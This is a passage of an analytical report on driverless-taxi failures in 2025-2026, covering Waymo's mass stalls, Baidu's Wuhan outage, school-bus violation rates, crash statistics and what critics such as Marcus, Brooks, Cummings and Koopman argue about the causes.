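The next mass stall in San Francisco, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront that day for a fireworks show over the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo had prepared by agreeing to limit where riders could hail its cars, sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and having a team ready to drive stuck cars manually. Reports of stalled Waymos still reached the centre more than two hours before the show began.

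More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the event and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. Videos and posts described by Gazetteer SF show others in long lines and stuck in a roundabout. Some ran out of battery power and sat for two hours because tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. Some drivers spent more than three hours behind Waymos. The company conceded that its cars had "contributed to congestion" but said the trouble had several causes.

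The flat batteries were probably a fault in fleet management. A stationary driverless electric car uses power mainly for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. Even if these drew five kilowatts, which is a guess, three hours in a jam would use 15 kilowatt-hours, about a sixth of the battery in the Jaguar that makes up most of Waymo's fleet. A car that ran flat in that time had probably arrived with little charge, and Waymo could have kept such cars away from an event where long delays were likely. Each car with a flat battery also made the jam worse, because neither the driving software nor remote staff could move it.

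At least two Waymos drove over fireworks that night. One caught fire on Connecticut Street, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Nobody was in it, according to a company spokesperson cited in an X post that UnderscoreSF (2026) reproduced. The other was carrying Rose Peterson and her fiancée. Peterson told the New York Times that a man ran into the road in front of the stopped car, put down a firework and lit it, and that the car then drove over it as it exploded.

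A firework is small and low, so the software may not have detected it. The man who ran out, bent down and ran away would have been much harder to miss, and most people would guess from his behaviour that the object was dangerous. It is more likely that the car tracked him and waited only until he was out of its path, but failed to interpret what he had done. No published record confirms this.

Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars and policy at the University of California, Berkeley, said the failures were foreseeable because large crowds are normal in a big city. The date and place of this event were public. Waymo's plan for it covered where riders could hail cars and who would move stuck ones, but apparently not how many cars the area could hold or how much charge they needed.

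### Managing the cars as one fleet

Cars that share software, staff and a data link tend to fail together, which an average failure rate doesn't show. Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis stalls for one hour in every 1,000. If the stalls are unrelated, about one car is stuck at any given time, and a small crew can deal with it. If the stalls all have the same cause, the average is the same, but no cars stall for 999 hours and then all 1,000 stop at once, which can block an evacuation route.

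Shortly after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued for managing robotaxis as a system. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he offered three explanations for the stalls, which he labelled as speculation. The cars may have lost contact with the office, they may have rejected everything the staff suggested, or Waymo may have sorted and assigned requests poorly. He had seen the last problem elsewhere in the industry, and he argued that it can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits this explanation best, though the company admitted only to having too many requests, not to handling them badly.

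Smith was particularly struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff have to free the cars in the right order. Suppose ten Waymos are stopped nose to tail and each has sent staff a request. Answering the front car first opens the road, but if staff answer the nine behind it first, no car moves until they reach the tenth request. A system that treats each car as a separate case lacks the information to choose which car to free first.

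For four years, he has also pushed SAE to set a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", its term for a safe stop, which can currently include a halt in the middle of a lane. He says a car that pauses in live traffic to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify as highly automated. A minimum standard would make it harder for a company to describe a blocked junction as a system working as designed, though it wouldn't clear a jam.

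#### Waymo's changes

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. It could also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a hearing on 2 March, it told the city's supervisors that it was giving its hotline staff more training and creating a triage system for operational problems. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity.

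Marking the region is probably the most useful of these changes, because cars then send fewer requests in the first place. But it also means that cars cross more dark junctions without a person checking. The safety of this depends on how often staff had been answering "no", which Waymo hasn't published. If they almost always said "yes", the checks added delay and little safety, but if they often said "no", removing the checks could replace traffic jams with collisions.

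The alert responds to a rise in requests, so a queue may already be forming when it goes off. On 20 December, Waymo had earlier signs of trouble, as traffic signals had been failing since noon and its own depots had lost power by 3 p.m. An alert tied to the outage would have given the company at least two more hours.

These changes were designed for the blackout and would not have kept batteries charged on 4 July, when crowds and gridlock caused the next mass stall. Taking cars off the road early, as Waymo did with part of its fleet before the November 2026 storm, works against many kinds of emergency, including ones that engineers haven't thought of, but only if someone predicts the emergency.

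San Francisco wants regulators to require broader preparation. In its February filing, the city asked for emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises to test them, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo had told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rule-making needed to address. That position became harder to defend after 4 July. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that month, arguing that companies should have to show they are ready for large crowds before they deploy cars at major events.

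### Wuhan: a stall without an official cause

Managing the cars centrally also creates a risk that a fault at the centre will affect all of them. This may have happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. From 8:57 p.m., Apollo Go cars stopped on main roads and elevated expressways across the city, according to a police report quoted by TechNode (2026). Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing.

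The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. The commonly cited figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to Reuters. Internet Info Agency (2026) also reported rear-end collisions, which is consistent with the police statement if nobody was hurt.

Many accounts go further and say that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which is plausible but not established. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, states this as fact but names no source. Internet Info Agency had reported that experts considered a similar explanation likely. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

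The pattern points to a shared cause. Cars on different roads are unlikely to meet the same obstacle on the same evening, but they can all lose a cloud service or receive the same faulty update. A bad map is another possible cause, since a map fault had already interrupted the service in Wuhan in August 2024.

One passenger said his car ran jerkily at first, turned a corner and stopped, and the screen displayed a message about an abnormality in the driving system. He pressed the emergency button, and within seconds an agent answered and told him there was a network fault. If the car placed that call over a mobile network, that mobile network was still working there, so the fault may have been in Baidu's own systems. Other passengers couldn't get through, perhaps because too many were calling. Ifeng mentions someone who spent almost two hours on an elevated road.

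If the link did fail, that was a support failure, but stopping in a live lane was a separate problem with the car's own response, which Baidu's engineers had presumably chosen in advance. They could have programmed the cars to continue slowly to the next exit or a wide shoulder. Zoox and Waymo say their cars can pull over without any connection, so this should be technically possible, although finding a safe place is harder on an elevated road.

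The stall also had consequences for other companies. China stopped issuing new licences for highly automated cars and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). In August Baidu updated its terms of service to list network failures, power cuts and hacking as known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. This may help Baidu in a dispute with a passenger, but it does not help a driver who hits a stationary robotaxi.

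### China's rule on driving without a link

China has since adopted a national safety standard that addresses this kind of failure. According to Ifeng's summary, the June 2026 draft requires the automated driving system to respond reasonably using its onboard software when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to remote staff.

Regulators issued the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a reference list whose compiler used language models and checked the results with experts. The standard is mandatory for passenger and goods vehicles that can drive themselves under at least some conditions. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance but does not say whether it keeps the wording from June.

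The final standard also requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and it specifies when and how a car must perform a fallback stop (Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026)). By that measure, a car should not stop in the fast lane of an expressway because it has lost its network connection, just as a competent driver would not stop there because their phone had lost its signal.

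The rule's effect will depend on the tests and on what counts as a "reasonable" response. Approval combines a review of the manufacturer's safety documents with tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. A single car that loses its link on a test track may pull over without trouble. But in Wuhan about 100 cars stopped in one evening, and if they had all headed for the same exits, they might have blocked the exits instead. To test for that, a company would have to cut the link to many cars at once, at least in simulation, and check where each one stops.

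Under Shanghai staffing rules that took effect on 30 October, a company must send someone within 15 minutes to a driverless test or demonstration car that cannot move. It must also have one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three with special approval. Waymo had one remote worker for every 43 cars in February, although the two jobs may not be the same. At one to three, a fleet of 829 cars would need 277 people on duty, enough to answer a surge of questions in a few minutes. They would be of little use if the link to the cars failed. The company would then depend on the cars' own fallback and on its road crews. After a stall as large as Wuhan's, it would have to send those crews to about 100 places within 15 minutes.

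## How often the failures happen and whether repairs last

Between mid-August 2025 and 10 February 2026, about 8,000 vehicles illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, and 25 of them were Waymos. Waymo can look almost blameless or 65 times worse than other drivers, depending on what those 25 violations are divided by.

### One count, several rates

Waymos made up only 0.3% of the vehicles that illegally passed school buses, according to *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, a School Transportation News column by the business speaker Jim Harris. But Harris counts just over 100 Waymos among the 2.1 million vehicles in the Austin area, so one Waymo in four passed a bus illegally, compared with one in 263 other vehicles.

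Like Koopman's estimate for school buses, these figures do not account for how much more of the day a robotaxi spends on the road. Harris's fleet figure of a hundred cars also looks too low. Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2025 and, by its own count, 15.8 million three months later. To cover the difference, a hundred cars would have had to average more than 23 mph day and night, without stopping to charge. Using the roughly 200 cars Waymo had there in January lowers the ratio from 65 to about 33.

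Miles driven are a better denominator. Waymo's mileage totals don't line up with the school year, but its Austin cars must have driven between about 6 and 12.5 million miles in that period. The lower figure assumes an even pace throughout 2025, and the upper one assumes that they did all of that year's driving after mid-August. That gives two to four violations per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives 9.44 billion miles for human drivers in the Austin urban area in 2024, excluding freeways. If that mileage is scaled to the same six months, human drivers committed about 1.7 violations per million miles. This comparison probably makes Waymo look worse than it should, because the urban area includes suburbs, and the count of 8,000 leaves out violations involving those suburbs' own school buses.

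The fairest way to measure the failure rate is per encounter with a stopped school bus, since the cars also drive at times when no school buses are running. Waymo appears to have given only one figure for school bus encounters. In a January statement quoted by Education Week, its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, mentioned "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country.

If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000 encounters a week, Austin's share would be 200 to 900, because the city had about a tenth of Waymo's miles that winter. The district recorded six violations in the roughly ten school weeks between mid-November and 10 February, which would be one for every 330 to 1,500 encounters.

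| Denominator | Waymo | Other drivers | Waymo's rate compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, using Harris's fleet figure | 1 in 4 | 1 in 263 | 65 times |
| Vehicles, with 200 Waymos | 1 in 8 | 1 in 263 | 33 times |
| Million miles | 2 to 4 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.4 times |
| Encounters, winter only | 1 in 330 to 1 in 1,500 | Unknown | Unknown |

Peña did not define "encounter." If he included buses moving in traffic, Waymo's failure rate at stopped buses was higher than the table shows.

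The human rate is unknown because the district counts drivers who pass a bus illegally but not those who stop. Its 519 buses each recorded about one illegal pass every seven school days. If each bus met 80 drivers a day while loading, which is a guess, about one in 560 passed illegally. That rate is within Waymo's range. Peña's claim that Waymo is better than human drivers around school buses is therefore unproven, and so is Koopman's estimate that it is perhaps ten times worse.

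### Why a rising count may mislead

Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and 271 million by June 2026. In Austin, it drove about as far in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. A failure that happened once a week there in 2025 would therefore have happened about twice a week in early 2026, even if the software had not got worse.

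Larger fleets also encounter rare situations more often. By spring 2026 Waymo was driving nearly four million miles a week, so something that happens once in ten million miles came up every two or three weeks. Koopman says a company with more than about a hundred cars can no longer ignore problems that used to be too rare to matter, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*.

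Recall counts are a poor measure of how often failures happen. The Star's article counted three Waymo recalls between December 2025 and August 2026, compared with three in the previous 22 months. That is more than twice as many per month, but the fleet had more than quintupled since early 2025. A single recall can also cover one incident or dozens. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp said the rate of unusual failures was falling as the company expanded, which may be true, but she gave no figures.

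The number of recorded failures also depends on whether anyone checks for them. FOX 7 Austin reported that Austin's school district checked its camera footage for Waymos only because of the incident in Atlanta. Otherwise, the district's official count might still be zero.

Viral videos are even more selective. People film a robotaxi because it has no driver, and they rarely post a clip of one that gives way correctly. Of the six vehicles that passed the Austin bus in the NTSB's case of 12 January, five had human drivers, but the investigation is about the Waymo. A video can prove that a failure happened, but ten videos of the same jam show only one jam. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says that Chinese government censors take down posts about robotaxi crashes and problems, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.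 A lack of videos from China is not evidence that the cars there work better.

A rate can also be misleading if the incidents and the miles come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by autonomous miles and gets 1.67 per million. The paper warns that its incidents include near misses and come from several jurisdictions, while its miles are only from California. These differences make the rate hard to compare with the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers nationally, even though the two numbers look similar.

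### Crashes compared with human drivers

Crashes have the best denominators for calculating failure rates, at least for Waymo. The newest comparison, by Waymo itself, covers driving up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It uses the crash reports the company must file with NHTSA, and other researchers can download the data and check the results.

The main independent study is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Robotaxi companies report tiny scrapes that most drivers would never mention, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Their answer was yes or maybe for only 22% of the 736 robotaxi crashes they examined, which involved several companies.

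The third comparison, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results.

| Authors | Waymo's driverless miles | Human baseline | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | All drivers on surface streets in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
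| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 222 billion miles by all drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims, adjusted for postcode | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |

Studies using three methods found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers. The percentage differences are more reliable than the underlying crash rates, which depend heavily on the method. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland, and make no such adjustment. Comparing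 Waymo's rate from one study with the human rate from the other would therefore be meaningless.

The human baseline in all these studies includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it the right one for deciding whether robotaxis make the streets safer than they are now. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS President David Harkey concluded that they do "on a limited scale". But Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a robotaxi safe. The human baselines in the first two comparisons also exclude freeways, so these comparisons provide little evidence about the danger to workers in a closed freeway lane.

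None of these results applies to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage. Tesla also withholds the descriptions of its crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This comparison can show, for example, that rear-end collisions make up a large share of a company's crashes, but not how often its cars crash.

### Few injuries, many blockages

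A car that stops when it is unsure rarely hits anyone, so this caution can lower the injury rate even as it blocks more streets. In spring 2026, Waymo drove about 170,000 miles a day in the Bay Area. At its San Francisco rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that means about one injury crash every nine days. During the blackout of December 2025, its cars made 1,593 long stops in San Francisco in one day. Those stops would count toward the injury rate only if someone was hurt in a crash with a Waymo.

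Waymo's crash figures also leave out some injuries connected with a stop. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police records omit vehicles that nothing touched. This makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, but it excludes cases like one in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car was not approved for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. A fifth collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

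Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo may have been partly to blame, it had usually stopped in the wrong place or stayed there too long. In Scottsdale, for example, a teenager got out of a Waymo while it was moving, and the car ran over the teenager's foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

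Half of the 48 rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, as any driver would, so over-cautious braking did not necessarily cause most of them. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars, though the sample was too small to rule out equal rates.

When a driverless taxi is empty, a crash can injure fewer people, but the car blocks an ambulance just as much as it would with passengers inside. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS comparison had nobody inside when they crashed. Of those crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes involving cars with passengers.

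### What is known about human drivers

American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses an estimated 43.5 million times a year, according to School Transportation News. That figure is extrapolated from an annual one-day survey of bus drivers, which is voluntary and covers 36 states and the District of Columbia. Harris also cites a NHTSA study of the reasons, in which over 30% of drivers did not care, 25% were in a hurry and 24% said they did not know the law. These reasons should not apply to Waymo's cars, so the software's ability to do the task is better judged against a careful driver. Whether it makes the road safer for children is better judged by comparing it with the average driver.

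There appears to be no comparable rate for people who drive into floodwater. Rescues and submerged cars show how often these attempts go wrong, but nobody seems to count the drivers who turn back or cross safely. Even for the Atlanta storm of May 2026, which caught both human drivers and a Waymo, nobody knows how many of either reached a flooded street. Cameras at a few underpasses that often flood could count both.

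There also seems to be no rate for human drivers who obstruct emergency vehicles. Traffic tickets count only the drivers whom police catch. San Francisco's fire department memos list 68 robotaxi incidents but offer no matching count for human drivers, because firefighters had a form for robotaxis and probably didn't write up every driver who was slow to move. Cameras on fire engines, like those on Austin's school buses, could count every vehicle the crew meets. They should also record how long each one stays in the way, because a driver who blocks an engine for five seconds does much less harm than a robotaxi that blocks it for five minutes.

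### How long the repairs held

| Failure | First known event | Remedy | Next known event | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 19 August 2025, Austin | Software update, complete by 17 November 2025 | 1 December 2025, Austin | 14 days |
| | | Further update, around late December 2025 | 12 January 2026, Austin | About three weeks, mostly school holidays |
| Closed lanes | 11 April 2026, Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving and better information on closures, after 20 April | 18 May 2026, Bay Area | Up to four weeks |
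| | | Software update, complete by 29 June | Between 1 October and 6 November 2026 | At least 94 days |
| | | Software update, 6 November | Probably 9 November 2026, Bay Area | 3 days |
| Floodwater | Early April 2026, San Antonio | Interim weather controls and map changes, 20 April | 20 May 2026, Atlanta | 30 days |
| | | Final software: none public by early December | | |

The first date for school buses comes from the Austin district's videos and is about a month before the first event in Waymo's recall filing.

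Counting days is a poor way to measure how well a repair worked, because the repair can't fail until a car meets the situation again. The 94 days for closed lanes may include several weeks with little freeway driving. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars returned to freeways on 25 June, but according to The Star, freeway routes returned in late July.

If a car fails in a proportion *p* of encounters, the chance of *n* encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 / *p*. After a repair, Waymo would therefore need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to show with reasonable confidence that its cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. At 200 to 900 encounters a week, that would take 3 to 15 school weeks in Austin.

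By this standard, Waymo's statement in November that it had received no citations since March is fairly good evidence for Austin, where every bus has cameras. Excluding the summer holidays, the period covers about 20 school weeks, or at least 4,000 encounters on the lower estimate. The later updates may have largely fixed the problem there, though not necessarily in cities without bus cameras. School Transportation News reported that in February Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had declined to confirm outright that the company had solved the problem.

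Waymo's cars encounter floods much less often than school buses. If they entered no floodwater during a dry summer, that would be almost no evidence that they had become better at judging it.

### Narrow patches or a growing fleet

The repair histories could mean that Waymo's patches fix particular cases but don't carry over to similar ones, or that the patches work but a growing fleet keeps encountering new variants. If growth were the whole explanation, the failure rate per encounter would stay level or fall, and the new failures would differ from the old ones. If the patches were too narrow, the same failure would soon return in similar situations.

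Growth can't explain the school bus violation of 1 December, which came soon after the update and involved an ordinary stopped bus. But the first update may have helped, since recorded violations in Austin fell from about 1.6 to 0.6 per school week.

We can check that decline against human violations, because school holidays and gaps in the camera records should affect both counts. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations by the time it had caught 19 Waymos, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Subtracting these from the February totals leaves only about 1,300 more violations, six of them by Waymos. On those numbers, human violations fell more steeply than Waymo's, and Waymo's share rose from about 0.3% to nearly 0.5%. The totals may not be comparable, since one counts mailed citations and the other illegal passes,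 but they still make the benefit of the first update less certain.

The evidence that patches fix only narrow problems is strongest for closed lanes. Waymo disclosed 13 entries into closed lanes in April and May and 11 in October and November. More freeway driving may explain some of the autumn entries, in which case the June update partly worked. But those entries were not a new kind of failure, because the software was meant to handle closed lanes.

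Koopman told Business Insider during the summer that the companies had been unable to fix their problems with floods and construction zones, The Next Web reported. The autumn entries support his claim about construction zones. His criticism on floods was premature in one respect, because Waymo had not announced a finished repair. The interim measures had not changed what a car does when it reaches the water, and a growing fleet will meet more sudden floods like Atlanta's.

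Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told the New York Times that the company wants its cars to handle unusual situations whether or not they have met them before. Waymo could test whether they can by publishing the number of encounters and failures in each city before and after each update. If failures fell only where the original incidents happened, the repair was too narrow. A similar fall in cities that supplied no examples for the repair would be good evidence that the software had learned something more general.

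## What the failures show about common sense and learning from data

Whether a fix also works in situations that weren't used to develop it depends largely on what the software has learned. Critics have argued for a decade that driverless systems lack common sense and that more data won't supply it. Developers expect more data, better simulation and larger models to close most of the gaps. Koopman focuses more on the operators, who decide whether to keep running the cars after learning of a fault.

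Of the five causes, interpretation failure is the closest match to a lack of "common sense." That term is loose, and if it covered every mistake a careful person would avoid, it would apply to every failure and so wouldn't help explain any particular one.

### Marcus and the missing general rule

*Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, an August 2023 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, repeats an example he first gave in 2016. A person who comes across a parade can work out that it is best to stop and wait, even with little experience of parades. Marcus argues that if a system has memorised its training data, its response depends on how closely the new scene resembles the old ones.

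In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus traces these failures to the way neural networks learn. The networks adjust to examples, so they do well on similar cases but can fail absurdly on very different ones. He cites a crash involving an overturned double trailer, something Koopman thought the system had not seen in training. Marcus wants software to have abstract rules, such as "don't run into big things", that apply whatever the thing looks like. He favours hybrids of neural networks and explicit rules, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he says they are starting to gain ground.

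A robotaxi with lidar should already be able to follow that rule, because lidar measures a solid object whether or not the software can identify it. But in many of the failures of 2025 and 2026, there was nothing big to hit. The closed lanes were clear between the cones, and the freeway ahead of the San Francisco traffic break was empty because the police were holding everyone back. The cars needed to infer that an open space was out of bounds, which is much harder to write as a rule.

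Explicit rules also depend on correct perception. Cruise's software had a rule much like the one Marcus wants: after a collision, it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The car still dragged the pedestrian because the software had wrongly located her beside the car instead of in front of it. Similarly, a rule against passing a stopped school bus works only if the system recognises that the bus's signals are on, and a hybrid system would still rely on neural networks for that.

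Marcus has been too pessimistic about how well driverless cars' skills transfer between cities. In 2016 he doubted that a system trained among the relaxed drivers of Palo Alto would cope with New York. In *Review of past predictions*, he expected driverless cars in 2025 to stay in a modest number of cities, mainly in the West and in good weather. Waymo added Austin and Atlanta that year and had reached 15 metropolitan areas by August 2026. Its expansion chief, Franklin Trujillo, told the New York Times that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining, The Star reported. Ordinary driving skills do seem to transfer, although Waymo's maps also help. Marcus was more accurate about the weather, as Waymo's storm closures show.

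### Brooks and the delivery truck

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) describes an incident outside his house on a steep San Francisco street in November 2025. A FedEx driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side of the parked truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed up, but it tried twice more. After a long pause it turned and drove back up the hill, and Brooks inferred that a remote worker had redirected it. He writes that any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

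This looks like an interpretation failure. The car had evidently detected Brooks, because it backed away from him, but it didn't infer that a man who keeps walking toward a car probably has a reason. Brooks also says the car hadn't seen the delivery driver, but he couldn't have known that from the street. His phrase "any human driver" is also too strong, because impatient people often squeeze past delivery trucks, though few of them would need to be turned back three times.

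A human driver could also have wound down the window and asked a bystander. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, points out that bystanders cannot communicate with a Waymo as they do with a human driver. Some of what looks like common sense in human drivers is information that bystanders have just told them.

Brooks's larger complaint is that the cars still depend on people, although the companies promised that they would drive themselves. He counts three groups at Waymo: agents who talk to riders, staff who advise the cars, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing doors that passengers leave open. That is a fair objection to the word "driverless", but needing someone to close a door doesn't show that a car lacks common sense.

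Brooks is less reliable on the San Francisco blackout. The cars that got stuck were mostly waiting for staff to confirm that they could go. To Brooks they seemed to be waiting for green lights that never came, which would have shown a striking lack of common sense. He calls the confirmation check a debugging feature that Waymo should have dealt with before it expanded. If so, the stalls are evidence of poor preparation by Waymo rather than poor reasoning by the cars.

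### Cummings and judgment under uncertainty

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues in the IEEE Spectrum essay *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that estimating probabilities is not the same as exercising judgment under uncertainty. She writes that a model can be good at guessing and still have no real knowledge to draw on when it must act on incomplete information.

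Cummings blames perception as well as a lack of common sense. She told the podcast host Krietzberg that the cars have difficulty "seeing the correct representation of the world" and that companies will never solve this. Her slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* (Cummings, 2025), draw on Californian crash data from 2022 and 2023 and group the problems under perception, planning and unexpected actions by others. Physics Today's *Q&A* (September 2026) reported that Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, wants designers to heed the hard lessons of aviation.

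The claim about uncertainty fits some cases better than others. On 12 January 2026, the Waymo in Austin sensibly stopped for the school bus and sent a person a query about whether the bus's signals were on, but the person gave the wrong answer. In May, Elliot Slade's Waymo entered a closed freeway lane south of San Francisco. He said it drove like a "frightened animal", swerving through the cones, speeding up and weaving past a truck and workers while highway patrol officers shouted at it to stop.

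Koopman's narrower criticism applies to both events. He told the New York Times that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation" and is then prone to overconfidence. A car can respond well when it detects uncertainty and still drive confidently into a situation it should have treated as uncertain.

In The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026), Cummings also links the school bus violations to what she sees as Waymo's shift towards end-to-end learning, which she calls "faddish". She thinks the incidents have the hallmarks of a change of architecture. The timing gives her theory some support. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, described the company's work with generative AI as experimental in August 2025, the month of the faulty software release. By December, Waymo was presenting a foundation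 model, trained end to end, as the core of its system.

But Waymo has not disclosed when the new architecture reached its cars. In its recall, Waymo attributed the problem to changed predictions and a wrong ranking, either of which could occur in an older modular system. The first violation recorded on video in Austin also occurred on 19 August, a day before the release date. Koopman, who raised a similar possibility about end-to-end learning, also said that nobody should try to get ahead of the NTSB's findings on the cause.

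### What developers expect from data

Waymo used to have separate models for jobs such as spotting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. It now prefers a few large models, so that they learn what matters in a scene from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". It expects the same gains from scale that language models have had.

Yet Waymo doesn't believe that data and scale are enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are relying more heavily on such systems, which they describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because it would lose much of its lead if end-to-end systems were enough.

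The company also maintains that nothing can replace driving with nobody at the wheel, because it reveals situations that test drivers and simulations may hide. The record supports this, but such driving also means that passengers, road workers and firefighters face some of these situations before the software has learned to handle them.

If the cars needed only more examples, they should stop failing in common situations first. Waymo's record with school buses offers some support for this, since the company reported no citations between March and November 2026. But its cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn, despite the examples from the spring. Either there were too few examples, or the training did not teach the software what the examples had in common.

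### Koopman and the operators' choices

Koopman asks what should make a company suspend operations when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic law. He also argues that if the school bus fault was old, Waymo had either missed it or failed to act on it, and if it was new, the miles driven on earlier software had not shown how the new version would behave. The evidence suggests that both are partly true, because the fault that led to the recall arrived with the August release, but at least one violation happened before then.

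He told Business Insider, according to The Next Web, that riders should expect robotaxis to do "inexplicably weird things" at times, and that the challenge is to keep them harmless. On this view, a company can take precautions before it understands every failure.

His explanation fits nearly every case, but partly because an operator can prevent any failure by keeping its cars off the road. A fairer test is whether the company had some warning and could have taken a reasonably cheap precaution.

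| Case | Likeliest cause | Would better inference have helped? | Did the operator have a warning and a cheap precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police traffic break, San Francisco | Interpretation failure | Yes | Little warning of this kind of event |
| Officer hidden from view | Interpretation failure, probably | Yes | None known |
| Firework lit in front of a car, 4 July | Interpretation failure, probably | Yes | Yes: fewer cars near the crowd |
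| Closed lanes, Bay Area, May | Failed recognition, perhaps with wrong priorities | Yes | Yes: stay off freeways until the fix was ready |
| Floodwater, San Antonio | Wrong priorities, probably with an underestimate of the danger | Partly | Yes: pause service in heavy rain |
| School buses, recall fault | Wrong priorities | Partly | Yes, once the pattern was clear: avoid school bus hours |
| Blackout stalls, San Francisco | Support failure | Little | Yes: recall more cars in the afternoon |
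| Flat batteries, 4 July | Fleet management | No | Yes: send only well-charged cars |

Koopman's explanation best accounts for repeated failures and the amount of harm they did, but it can't explain why the first car went wrong. The critics explain that better, especially in the case of the traffic break, where an outsider would have understood what the police wanted and the company had little reason to expect the problem that day.

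An opinion article in CTech goes further and treats all such failures as signs that the cars lack one human ability, common sense. It proposes measuring common sense during routine driving, for example by checking whether a car anticipates that a parked truck may hide a pedestrian. This is a good idea because routine driving supplies far more data than incidents do. But the causes in the table vary widely, which is a reason to doubt that one score would be enough. For example, a car could slow down beside every parked truck and still lose track of a police officer who steps behind one.

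### A lifetime of driving and a fleet's miles

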